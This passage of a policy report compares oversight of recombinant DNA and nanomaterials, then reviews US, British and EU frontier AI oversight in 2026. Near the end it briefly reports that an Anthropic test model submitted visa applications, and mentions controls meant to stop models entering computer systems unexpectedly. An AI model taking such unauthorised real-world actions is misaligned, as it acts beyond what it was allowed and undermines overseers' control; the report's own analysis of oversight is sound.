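The EPA already had some compulsory powers. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the agency before manufacturing a new chemical commercially. But the EPA identifies a chemical by its molecules, not its particle size, so a nanoscale version of a familiar chemical such as titanium dioxide does not count as new. Carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, count as new unless they are already on the agency's list.

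Between January 2005 and the end of 2008 the EPA reviewed more than fifty notices for new nanomaterials. It restricted how companies could use some of them, required gloves and respirators, limited releases into the environment and in some cases ordered tests. It had much less information about nanoscale versions of existing chemicals.

In January 2008 the EPA opened a voluntary programme to learn more about nanoscale materials. The basic part asked companies for information they already had, and the in-depth part asked them to sponsor new tests. Staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and spoke at over 30 meetings. According to the interim report, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2009), 29 companies and associations had reported 123 materials by 8 December. About half of the materials on the report's list came from a single supplier, Strem Chemicals. Only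 four companies offered to help with testing.

The EPA estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had gone unreported. It compared the submissions with a database of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products. The estimate is rough because both sources contained unverified supplier claims and products that the act doesn't cover.

The response looks better when counted by chemical, but the programme still missed most of the market. Under this method, titanium dioxide particles with the same molecular structure count once, whatever their size. The agency identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. Participants had reported 28 of them, but only 15 as commercial products.

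The voluntary reporting program also produced little evidence about safety. Most participants described their materials' properties and uses and the precautions they took, but very few sent studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment.

The EPA still called the programme successful, because in less than a year it had learned things it would not otherwise have known. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), a campaign group's press release, emphasised the missing 90 per cent. The EPA's later statements support the critics. In April 2009 it said the data were too weak for general conclusions about the hazards, and an official said it might soon decide to regulate, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Reaction to lack of industry data contributions in the voluntary Nanoscale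 Materials*.

### Why companies held back

Reporting could bring legal trouble. The EPA found that 18 of the reported materials might be new chemicals, which would require notice before commercial production. The interim report carried a disclaimer that it was not an official legal position. This should have relieved several participants, according to a law firm's blog post, *Interim report lukewarm response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* (Technology Law Source, 2009). But the EPA did use what it learned to pursue several companies that needed to file notices. A company that stayed out of the programme was less likely to attract this attention.

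Companies also worried about revealing secrets and attracting bad publicity. Many participants marked information as confidential, and two would not let the EPA publish even their names. An investment analyst told Schmidt that companies that didn't use nanomaterials had begun to say so in their shareholder reports. The head of a nanotechnology trade group said "fear-mongering" discouraged companies from advertising their use of the technology.

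These explanations come mostly from officials, lawyers and analysts, so it is hard to know which mattered most to the companies that didn't report. But those companies had little to lose by not reporting. The biotechnology companies that volunteered for RAC review in the early 1980s feared that Congress would pass a law if they didn't cooperate, but the nanotechnology companies seem to have felt less pressure.

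### Compulsory reporting

In early 2009 California gave companies that made, imported or exported carbon nanotubes in the state about a year to disclose information on the nanotubes' toxicity and environmental effects. Canada announced a broader demand for information at about the same time, covering organisations that made or bought more than a kilogram of nanomaterials a year.

France created a national register, and since 2013 companies have had to declare each year any nanomaterials they make, import or distribute in amounts of 100 grams or more. The EPA said in 2009 that it was considering a reporting rule but did not issue one until 2017. The rule covered many nanomaterials and required their manufacturers and processors to report once what they made, how much of it they made, how people might be exposed to it, and any health and safety data they already had.

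Regulators learn more about the market than about the hazards from mandatory reporting, because a company that has never tested its material has no results to submit. The EPA recognised this in 2009, when it said it would also consider using a separate power to require new tests, but it did not use that power in the 2017 rule.

The European Union's experience shows that compulsory reporting can also be incomplete. Since January 2020, companies have had to include data on nanoscale forms when they register chemicals. According to the trade association NIA (2020), regulators had received submissions covering 54 substances by the end of May, and the EU's chemicals agency later estimated that about 300 substances were probably on the market in nanoscale form. The submissions therefore covered only about 18 per cent of the estimated total.

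That is a smaller share of chemicals than the EPA's voluntary programme had reached, but the comparison is unfair to the EU rule because the two agencies estimated the size of the market differently, and the EU had already reduced its estimate from 375. An industry group also said that 30 per cent of the pigments, dyes and fillers on an official EU list of nanomaterials did not belong there. The main advantage of a compulsory rule is that regulators can pursue companies that do not comply.

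The rule also burdened companies, which complained that they lacked access to the methods they needed. The agency asked whether there were enough laboratories to do the work.

Regulators still have trouble getting this information. In 2025 the British marine science agency Cefas surveyed suppliers of chemicals to the offshore industry, partly on behalf of a Dutch regulator. Cefas received so little data that it decided to email individual companies that had not answered its questions, according to its *Nanomaterial survey follow up in 2026* (2026).

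Bosso (2016) argues in *Settling into the midstream* that the United States kept fitting nanomaterials into laws from the 1970s because organised interests could not agree on changes. He thought fundamental reform unlikely without a crisis. Congress did overhaul the Toxic Substances Control Act in June 2016, soon after his article appeared, so he may have been too pessimistic. But nanomaterials were not the main reason for that reform, and the 2017 rule still relied on the agency's old power to demand information.

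### What companies said about their own precautions

Companies could take precautions without telling a regulator. In the summer of 2006, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, invited 357 organisations around the world to answer 60 questions about safety. *Health and Safety Practices in the Nanomaterials Workplace* (Conti, Killpack and colleagues, 2008) reports that 82 took part, including 58 companies and 23 research laboratories.

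Of the 82 organisations, 73 reported having a general health and safety programme, and 57 reported having a safety programme or formal training specifically for nanomaterials. Yet 35 said their nanomaterials posed no special risks, and only 25 described any. Many organisations therefore seem to have taken precautions just in case.

Of the 78 organisations that answered a question about monitoring, 53 did not check the workplace for nanoparticles. Some respondents turned off the fan in the fume hood, a ventilated cabinet that protects the user, to keep it from sucking away their powder. One organisation advised employees who had inhaled particles to drink milk and eat unrefined sugar, a remedy with some support from experiments on rats.

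Existing safety staff made a large difference to whether organisations had safety measures for nanomaterials. Of the 60 organisations with a general safety programme and staff to run it, 46 had such measures, compared with none of the nine that had neither. Beliefs about risk also mattered for more demanding precautions, such as air monitoring. Of the 25 organisations that monitored the air, 14 thought their materials posed special risks, compared with 10 of the 53 that did not monitor it.

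Organisations most often cited a lack of useful information and consistent guidelines as obstacles to doing more. This suggests that the research NEHI was trying to coordinate could have changed behaviour if it had reached these organisations. Only 22 organisations tested their materials for toxicity or paid someone else to do so, and several said that cost also limited how much they could test.

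The survey probably makes the industry look more careful than it was. Less than a quarter of those invited took part, careful organisations had more reason to accept, and nobody visited to check the answers. Conti and colleagues promised confidentiality, which gave respondents less reason to lie, and some admitted to poor practices, but this could not correct for the organisations that declined.

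### Precautions in research laboratories

An online survey of researchers between April and June 2009 produced more worrying results. Balas, Santamaria and colleagues at the University of Zaragoza in Spain received 240 responses to questions about materials, protection, waste and rules. Nearly half of the respondents said their institution had no rules for handling nanomaterials, and another 27 per cent didn't know, according to Chemistry World's *Many researchers working with nanomaterials use inadequate protection, if any at all*. By contrast, a university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to have a biosafety committee and follow written rules.

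About a quarter of the respondents did not know whether their particles could become airborne during production, and 22 per cent said that they could. Researchers who knew about this hazard were more likely to wear a mask but often chose one that didn't work, as the percentages given by Santamaria, in *Nanosafety in Research Laboratories*, show:

| Respiratory protection | All respondents | Those who said particles could become airborne |
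|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 per cent | 29.8 per cent |
| Mask without a filter | 24.4 per cent | 36.2 per cent |
| Anything better | 26.8 per cent | 34.0 per cent |

Awareness of the hazard was associated with a large increase in mask-wearing but only a small increase in effective protection. Better equipment already existed. In tests that Santamaria cites, conventional high-efficiency filters captured nanoparticles well, and the main danger was a poorly fitting mask.

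Although 81 per cent thought nanomaterial waste should be treated as hazardous until proven safe, 85 per cent either handled it like ordinary chemical waste or took no special steps. Some of the 85 per cent may still have been handling it correctly, because the University of California's guidelines at the time recommended following the rules for hazardous chemical waste.

Like the Santa Barbara survey, this one relied on people's own accounts. The head of a Swiss nanotechnology company told Chemistry World that the researchers he knew were more careful than the results suggested.

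Santamaria wanted scientists to regulate themselves until governments wrote rules. He suggested that journals require authors to describe their safety precautions in every paper on nanomaterials, according to Nanowerk's *Questionable safety practices in nanotechnology labs around the world* (2010). Researchers need to publish, so they would have had a reason to comply, but journals would still have had to trust their descriptions.

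The Swiss university EPFL wrote its own rules. It had about 100 laboratories using more than 300 processes with nanomaterials, and a conventional risk assessment of them all would have taken around 2,000 working days. *Management of nanomaterials safety in research environment* describes a quicker system that sorts laboratories into three hazard classes and matches precautions to each. Like the containment levels for recombinant DNA, this system let people choose precautions before anyone had measured the exact risk.

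### A later survey

In late 2019 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) used a survey to find out whether its guidance had reached the people handling nanomaterials. It identified 601 companies, universities and government bodies in the United States and Canada, but only 45 completed the survey (Neu-Baker, Eastlake and Hodson, 2022, *Results of the 2019 Survey of Engineered Nanomaterial Occupational Health and Safety*).

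Everyone who answered the question about protective equipment said their workers used gloves. Three-quarters of respondents said their organisations trained staff to handle nanomaterials, but only about a third monitored workers' exposure. In the 2006 survey, 14 of 25 North American organisations had monitored the workplace. The two surveys show no sign of improvement, though their samples are too small and too different to show that practice got worse. Most organisations in the later survey handled less than a kilogram a day and had three or fewer people in contact with the material, so some may have seen little need for monitoring.

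Just over a third of respondents had used at least one NIOSH resource. Large organisations were much more likely to have done so. Six of the eight with more than 250 employees had used the NIOSH guide for research laboratories, compared with three of the 13 with ten or fewer. Small companies probably needed the help more, since they are less likely to employ a safety specialist.

NIOSH also visits workplaces for free and writes recommendations, but Neu-Baker and colleagues, two of whom worked for NIOSH, acknowledge that nobody knows how closely companies follow these recommendations. NIOSH could therefore show that some people read its advice, but not that the advice made workers safer.

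### Social scientists in the laboratory

The US government also paid for attempts to influence researchers while they were still planning their experiments. In October 2005 the National Science Foundation funded the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University. Its director, David Guston, describes its approach as "anticipatory governance" in an appendix to *Innovative and responsible governance of nanotechnology for societal development*. The centre studied possible futures for the technology, involved the public in discussing them, and brought social scientists and humanities scholars into nanotechnology research.

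Erik Fisher, who later joined the centre, had developed a way of doing the last of these in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. A social scientist spends months in the laboratory and regularly asks researchers about a decision they are making. They discuss what the researcher is taking into account, what the alternatives are and what might follow from each. Fisher and two colleagues called this "midstream modulation" in 2006, because it happens after the research is funded but before there is a product. Fisher later led a project that placed doctoral students in laboratories in several countries.

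Suppose a student is choosing a catalyst for growing carbon nanotubes. The visitor might ask why the student prefers it, whether another would work and how the laboratory will dispose of what is left over. The visitor can't forbid anything, but while answering, the student may notice a safer option that costs nothing extra. Fisher and his collaborators have described similar modest changes, including in how researchers handled materials and disposed of waste.

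The evidence for these effects is fairly weak. It consists mainly of case studies, often written by the person who asked the questions. Laboratories that welcome a social scientist are probably more open to change than most, and some researchers might have made the same changes without a visitor. The case studies make it plausible that regular questions can improve decisions in a willing laboratory, but they provide little evidence about laboratories that would refuse a visitor.

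## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The bodies that oversaw recombinant DNA and nanotechnology differed most in what could happen to a researcher who ignored them. The RAC has two rows in the table because its laboratory rules and its gene therapy reviews worked differently.

| Body | Legal basis | Source of leverage | Members | Individual projects? | Openness | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
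| RAC, laboratory rules | NIH's power to fund research | Loss of NIH grants | Almost all scientists at first; about a third outsiders from late 1978 | Only disputed or exceptional ones | Open, except for company secrets | Local committees took over by about 1982 |
| RAC, gene therapy | Same | NIH director's approval until 1997, then advice only | Scientists, ethicists, lawyers and lay people | All at first, later only novel ones | Open | Reviews ended in 2019 |
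| GMAG | None at first; workplace safety law from 1978 | Safety inspectors relied on its advice | Scientists, trade unionists, managers and public members | Yes | Closed | Gave way to a new committee in 1984 |
| Local biosafety committees | NIH Guidelines | Power to withhold approval, backed by NIH grants | At least five, two from the community | Yes | Minutes online since June 2025 | Still at work |
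| P3CO committee | Health department policy | Advice on federal funding | Unnamed federal officials | Yes | Closed | A new policy replaced it in 2026 |
| NExTRAC | Advisory committee charter | None of its own | Up to 25 voting members | No | Open | Stopped meeting in 2025 |
| NSET and NEHI | White House council; 2003 Act | None over agency budgets | Agency officials | No | Published plans, no duty to meet openly | Still at work |

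Few of these bodies had a law written for their technology. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual American approach as adapting existing statutes and adding guidance and voluntary programmes. Britain similarly used a workplace safety act to support GMAG. Congress passed a law specifically for nanotechnology, but the committees that coordinate the field are among the weakest in the table.

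A committee's openness did not predict its strength either. GMAG worked in private and set precautions for actual experiments, while NExTRAC met in public and mostly wrote reports.

### The Minnesota comparison

Researchers at the University of Minnesota compared oversight systems more formally, looking for models for nanobiotechnology, which includes tiny particles that carry drugs or genes into cells. *Nanotechnology, risk, and oversight* describes learning from older technologies either by comparing individual products with similar ones already on sale or by comparing whole fields. The Minnesota group studied five American systems that nanobiotechnology products might fall under, which covered drugs, medical devices, workplace chemicals, gene therapy, and genetically engineered organisms in food.

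*An Integrated Approach to Oversight Assessment for Emerging Technologies* (Kuzma, Paradise and colleagues, 2008) develops the criteria from historical research and expert opinion, and narrows 66 candidates to 28. Most of the 28 concern how an oversight system developed or how it worked, such as whether the public had a say and how well officials enforced the rules. One measures how much the system had changed. The other five cover outcomes: public confidence, innovation, health and safety, the fair distribution of health effects, and the environment.

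Each expert then scored one system from 0 to 100 on every criterion. In *Developing U.S. Oversight Strategies for Nanobiotechnology*, Paradise, Wolf and colleagues counted an average above 60 as a strength and one below 40 as a weakness. Drug regulation scored 83 for the data it demanded, while workplace chemical regulation scored 37. After also considering published research, the team judged that all five systems had too little money when they were set up and too little capacity afterwards.

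Only five experts scored gene therapy oversight. They rated the NIH above the FDA for public input, 78 to 58, and below it for enforcement, 63 to 80. Both results fit the history. The experts also gave the NIH 82 for monitoring, although its committees had not heard about six deaths. Wolf and colleagues thought the history contradicted that score and did not count monitoring as a strength.

#### Which features went together

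The team looked for pairs of criteria whose scores rose and fell together in all four other systems. They set a minimum correlation of 0.7, at which about half the variation in one score goes with variation in the other (0.7² = 0.49). Five features formed a group: public input, transparency, financial resources, use of evidence and the ability to deal with uncertainty.

None of the features was associated with better outcomes in all four systems. Paradise and colleagues thought this was most likely because no single approach works everywhere. The study of engineered organisms had reached a more hopeful conclusion, quoted by Robbin Johnson (2009) in *Emerging Technologies Oversight*, that public input, capacity and stringent data requirements help to produce good health and environmental outcomes.

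These correlations compare experts rather than oversight systems. An expert who thought a system was transparent usually also thought it took account of the public, but that doesn't show that making a system more transparent would improve anything else about it.

An expert's general opinion of a system could also produce such a pattern. In the study of engineered organisms by Kuzma and colleagues, the three industry experts gave an average score of 71, while the two experts from campaign groups averaged 31. The researchers did not adjust for experts who scored generously or harshly because they wanted to preserve the disagreement. But general approval can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have linked the features to the outcomes.

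The lack of a link to outcomes is also weak evidence. To count, a link had to appear in all four surveys, each with only 14 to 20 respondents, so the test could easily have missed a real one. The researchers chose the experts themselves, and more than half were academics. A score of 50 could mean either "average" or "I don't know". Above all, the outcome scores were opinions rather than measurements of injuries or pollution.

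Johnson adds that a list of good features doesn't show how much of each a system needs, or which to give up when they conflict. He would vary the approach by stage: strict containment during research, when nobody knows the risk, then a scientific assessment of the product, and finally help in persuading consumers to accept it. The first two stages roughly match the division of work between the RAC and the product regulators. The third is a poor job for an overseer, because an agency trying to win acceptance for a product has a reason to play down new evidence against it.

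### Why some bodies changed practice

#### Control of money or permits

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the EPA, which used compulsory and voluntary methods on the same industry at about the same time. It could impose precautions on companies when they gave the legally required notice of a new nanomaterial, but its voluntary programme missed most of the market. NEHI, which controlled neither permits nor budgets, also had to rely on persuasion.

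The 1974 pause is the main evidence that oversight can work without control over money or permits, since scientists observed it without any threat of punishment. Many British laboratories also sent proposals to GMAG before the law required them to. But the pause lasted only months and covered few experiments. Such control probably matters more when a rule is burdensome and has no end date.

Even power over grants may not be enough to get researchers to report problems. Gene therapy researchers told the FDA about deaths that they did not report to the NIH, which had that power. The FDA could stop a trial, but it also kept reports confidential, so this case doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

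#### Review of individual projects

A committee that sees actual plans can ask for specific changes. The RAC's doubts led the Berkeley researchers to cut their frost trial from six sites to one. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the most important feature of gene therapy oversight was forcing researchers to disclose information. Wolf has also argued that the RAC was more than advisory, because a moratorium in its "Points to Consider" held back germ-line gene therapy. It is hard to judge how much the moratorium achieved without knowing how many researchers were ready to try the therapy.

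The RAC's laboratory rules are evidence against this explanation, because they changed practice in the 1970s even though the committee itself reviewed few experiments. A committee can also review a project badly, as the court found in the frost case. After 1997 the RAC still discussed novel gene therapy trials, but investigators could ignore its letters. Project review seems to work mainly by giving a committee information, and the committee then needs some power to act on it.

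#### A local officer who applies the rule daily

In the 2006 survey of nanotechnology workplaces, organisations with safety staff and a general safety programme were far more likely than those with neither to take precautions specifically for nanomaterials. Careful organisations are more likely both to hire safety staff and to take precautions, so the staff may not explain the whole difference. Local biosafety committees provide some further evidence that existing safety arrangements can extend to other hazards, since many review work with natural pathogens that the NIH Guidelines don't cover.

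Some local committees overseeing recombinant DNA research did not meet for years, and the San Francisco insulin team broke the rules even though the NIH required local oversight. Local staff also need a rule to apply, and many nanotechnology researchers said they had none.

#### Fear of harsher law

Fear of legislation best explains why biotechnology companies without NIH grants volunteered for review. The threat was believable because some cities had already acted. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried to regulate the research before Cambridge did, and the Cambridge debate turned laboratory hazards into a question of urban public health instead of national research policy. A city concerned about public health had no reason to exempt privately funded laboratories. Most nanotechnology companies, which seem to have been under less pressure, ignored the voluntary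 schemes.

Fear of legislation can't explain why universities kept following the NIH Guidelines for decades after the bills in Congress failed. It also doesn't fully explain the 1974 pause, which began before Congress had considered any of those bills.

University laboratories in the late 1970s faced grant conditions, local committees and the threat of legislation together, so we can't tell from their behaviour which mattered most. The companies of the early 1980s are more informative because they feared legislation but weren't bound by grant conditions. Most seem to have complied, although hardly anyone checked whether they did.

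### Good oversight or low hazard?

Nobody traced a serious accident to recombinant DNA in the laboratory work that the 1976 rules covered. Either the precautions worked or there was little to prevent, and a clean record alone can't show which.

The expected harm from an organism depends on how often it reaches someone and how likely each exposure is to hurt them. Precautions mainly reduce the first, while the second depends mostly on the organism. If either is close to zero, few people will be hurt, so telling good oversight from low hazard requires counting exposures as well as injuries.

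Canada collects this information for human pathogens and toxins, and its laboratories must report incidents even when nobody falls ill. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) covers 928 reported events between 2016 and 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* counts 322 exposure incidents involving 668 people, nine of whom (1.3 per cent) became infected. The number of incidents measures how often precautions failed, and the infection rate how dangerous each exposure was.

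Suppose a similar register had recorded 668 people exposed to recombinant bacteria, none of whom fell ill. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true risk of illness would probably be no more than 3/668, or about 0.45 per cent per person. This would be good evidence of low hazard because the precautions had already failed in every case, but it would not rule out a rare organism that could start an epidemic.

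Nobody seems to have compiled such a count for the early years of recombinant DNA. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* points out that lists of laboratory accidents are incomplete, partly because they depend on people reporting their own accidents.

#### What the available evidence suggests

Infections in other microbiology work provide a rough comparison. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a 1976 survey that found 3,921 laboratory infections, of which more than half occurred in research laboratories and about 4.4 per cent were fatal. If recombinant DNA work had been as dangerous as handling natural pathogens, somebody would probably have noticed illnesses. But infections can be rare even with dangerous organisms. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* states that only 11 of the 639 releases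 reported in the United States between 2004 and 2010 involved an infection.

Cancer is harder to rule out because it can take decades to appear. In the 1980s several researchers under 50 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris developed rare cancers, which prompted an international study of people in similar jobs. *Mortality pattern among biological research laboratory workers* (Brown, Paulson and colleagues, 1996) followed 12,703 employees of British research institutes until the end of 1994. There were 395 deaths, 54 per cent of the number expected from national rates, and laboratory workers had a lower death rate than the institutes' other employees.

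This is reassuring, but people with jobs are generally healthier than the population as a whole, and many in the study were still young. Seven died of leukaemia when the researchers expected 5.8. With so few deaths, the true rate could have been anywhere from half to two and a half times the national rate. British safety rules also covered recombinant DNA work for much of this period, so even a larger study with the same result would not show whether it was due to the rules or to the low hazard.

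Direct experiments can measure the hazard separately, but they may create some of the danger they are meant to study. *Trust in Science* discusses this problem. The NIH's polyoma experiment largely avoided it by using a mouse virus in a maximum-containment laboratory. The researchers deliberately fed the bacteria to mice, so good containment could not explain why none became infected.

The relaxation of the rules in 1980 was also a test. If the stricter precautions had been preventing much illness, cases should have become more common, but no increase came to light. Together with the polyoma results, this suggests that low hazard was the main reason for the clean record in common experiments with *E. coli* K-12. These results provide little evidence about the pathogens and toxins that remained under tighter control. The NIH could have learned more by relaxing the rules at some laboratories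 first and counting exposures at all of them.

For nanotechnology the question is even harder to answer, because any disease might take years to develop and most workplaces in the 2006 survey did not check for particles. In gene therapy, by contrast, Jesse Gelsinger's death showed that the hazard was real, and two federal agencies had not prevented his death.

### Justified relaxation and loss of support

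It makes sense to reduce a committee's role when the uncertainty that justified it has declined. The bioethicist Nancy King, whose work Wolf and colleagues summarise, argues that the RAC's extra layer of review is useful when the science is complex and uncertain and when difficult ethical questions affect many projects. By that standard, officials should have new evidence about the hazard before they cut a committee's role. They should also show who will do any work that is still needed.

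The relaxation of the RAC's laboratory rules meets this standard best. The NIH held hearings, gathered evidence and kept stricter precautions for more dangerous work, while local committees took over routine review. GMAG's closure is a less clear case because worries about British competitiveness also contributed to it, but Britain kept the legal controls, so oversight continued.

The changes to gene therapy review in 1997 and 2019 were only partly justified. The FDA could review familiar treatments without the RAC's help, but neither it nor NExTRAC fully replaced the RAC's public discussion of new ones.

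NExTRAC's closure looks like a loss of support. The government gave cost as the reason, not evidence that new biomedical technologies needed less discussion, and it named no successor. The proposed cut to responsible development in the 2026 nanotechnology budget is similar. It was proportionally much deeper than the cut to the whole programme, although researchers still knew little about many of the materials already in use.

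## Frontier AI oversight at the end of 2026 and proposals for a standing body

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires an American company to show the government a frontier AI model before releasing it. Companies share models voluntarily with a government testing centre, and six have promised the White House they will hire auditors. Yet in June the government forced one company to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to limit a launch.

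### The government's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, and many other leading companies later joined them.

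CAISI's staff are government employees who need companies' consent to test their models. The early agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for informing the public about the tests.

The tests have led to some fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had corrected them within one business day. But any company would want to fix such flaws, so this doesn't show what would happen if CAISI advised against releasing a profitable model.

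### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary process for companies with powerful new models:

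1. The company asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
3. If the model counts, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The company and the government together choose which partners get the model early.

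The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen might not count. The Congressional Research Service says that major companies could also decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find every danger. The order also came with no new money.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for AI models. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress. However, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that a mandatory system would need the same kind of test that the order told officials to build.

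### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released publicly. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. But everyone lost public access, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Anthropic probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July.

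On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to start with a limited release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Later that month CNBC reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use new models early (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases.

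Critics on both the left and the right call this de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the supposedly voluntary order set up an involuntary approval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress thinks the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other company. OpenAI's own explanation is good evidence that the government influenced its launch, but not that the company acted out of fear, since it may have shared the government's security concerns.

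The government's motives are also in dispute. Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department over military uses of its models, and a critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that officials wanted to hurt the company. The Center for American Progress distrusts the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Without published criteria, outsiders can't easily tell whether the government acts for security or political reasons.

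### What the government has withheld

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported.

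The public can therefore read the order but not the detailed rules officials wrote under it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking test secret, since the details could help attackers or let companies train their models to pass. That doesn't justify hiding the rules on who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can object. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, warns in it that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or favour a company he had invested in. These cases are hypothetical, but such favouritism would be hard to detect under secret rules. Conner wants Congress to consider a power to restrict models temporarily,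 with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though later lists name SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

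The accord had no deadlines until the companies met officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates they agreed.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to check that models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
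| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect within the company |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but a company could meet the first deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

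### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials at the December meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael of the Defense Department. If all the other members are federal employees too, the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not require the task force to meet in public.

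The White House's AI task force is temporary. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also asked PCAST, the outside advisers who have reviewed the nanotechnology programme, for a report on cybersecurity risks, risks from biology and other technologies with military uses, and the control of models.

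*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first action after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and other problems early. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Companies may still take the warning seriously, because the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

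### Britain, the European Union and a company board

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models and studies their risks. It cannot demand access to a model, fine a company or stop a release. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports while testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. This suggests that companies find the institute's expertise useful, but a company that disliked the findings could stop cooperating.

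The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers under the AI Act of 2024. From August 2026 the act lets the European Commission, to which the office belongs, demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert the office to a dangerous model but cannot impose measures. The Commission's enforcement powers are too new to have much of a record. The act applies mainly to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally in California.

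The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release until the company deals with a safety concern. Managers brief the committee on safety tests before major launches, so it can act before the public knows about a model. But it depends on the company for information, and OpenAI's own governance structure determines who sits on it. In late 2025 its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever held up a release, so outsiders can't tell whether it has changed anything.

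### Who should be able to stop a release?

The main American proposals for a permanent system differ most on this question. OpenAI published its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the executive order. Anthropic published its plan eight days later, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his on 14 July. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a fourth, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August.

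| Plan | Who would test models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI, with regular checks by private assessors | Recommendations only |
| Anthropic | A system like the one for aircraft safety | Government could block or reverse a release |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body | Review would eventually be a condition of US release |
| ARI | Government examiners, later with private help | Emergency orders, subject to court review |

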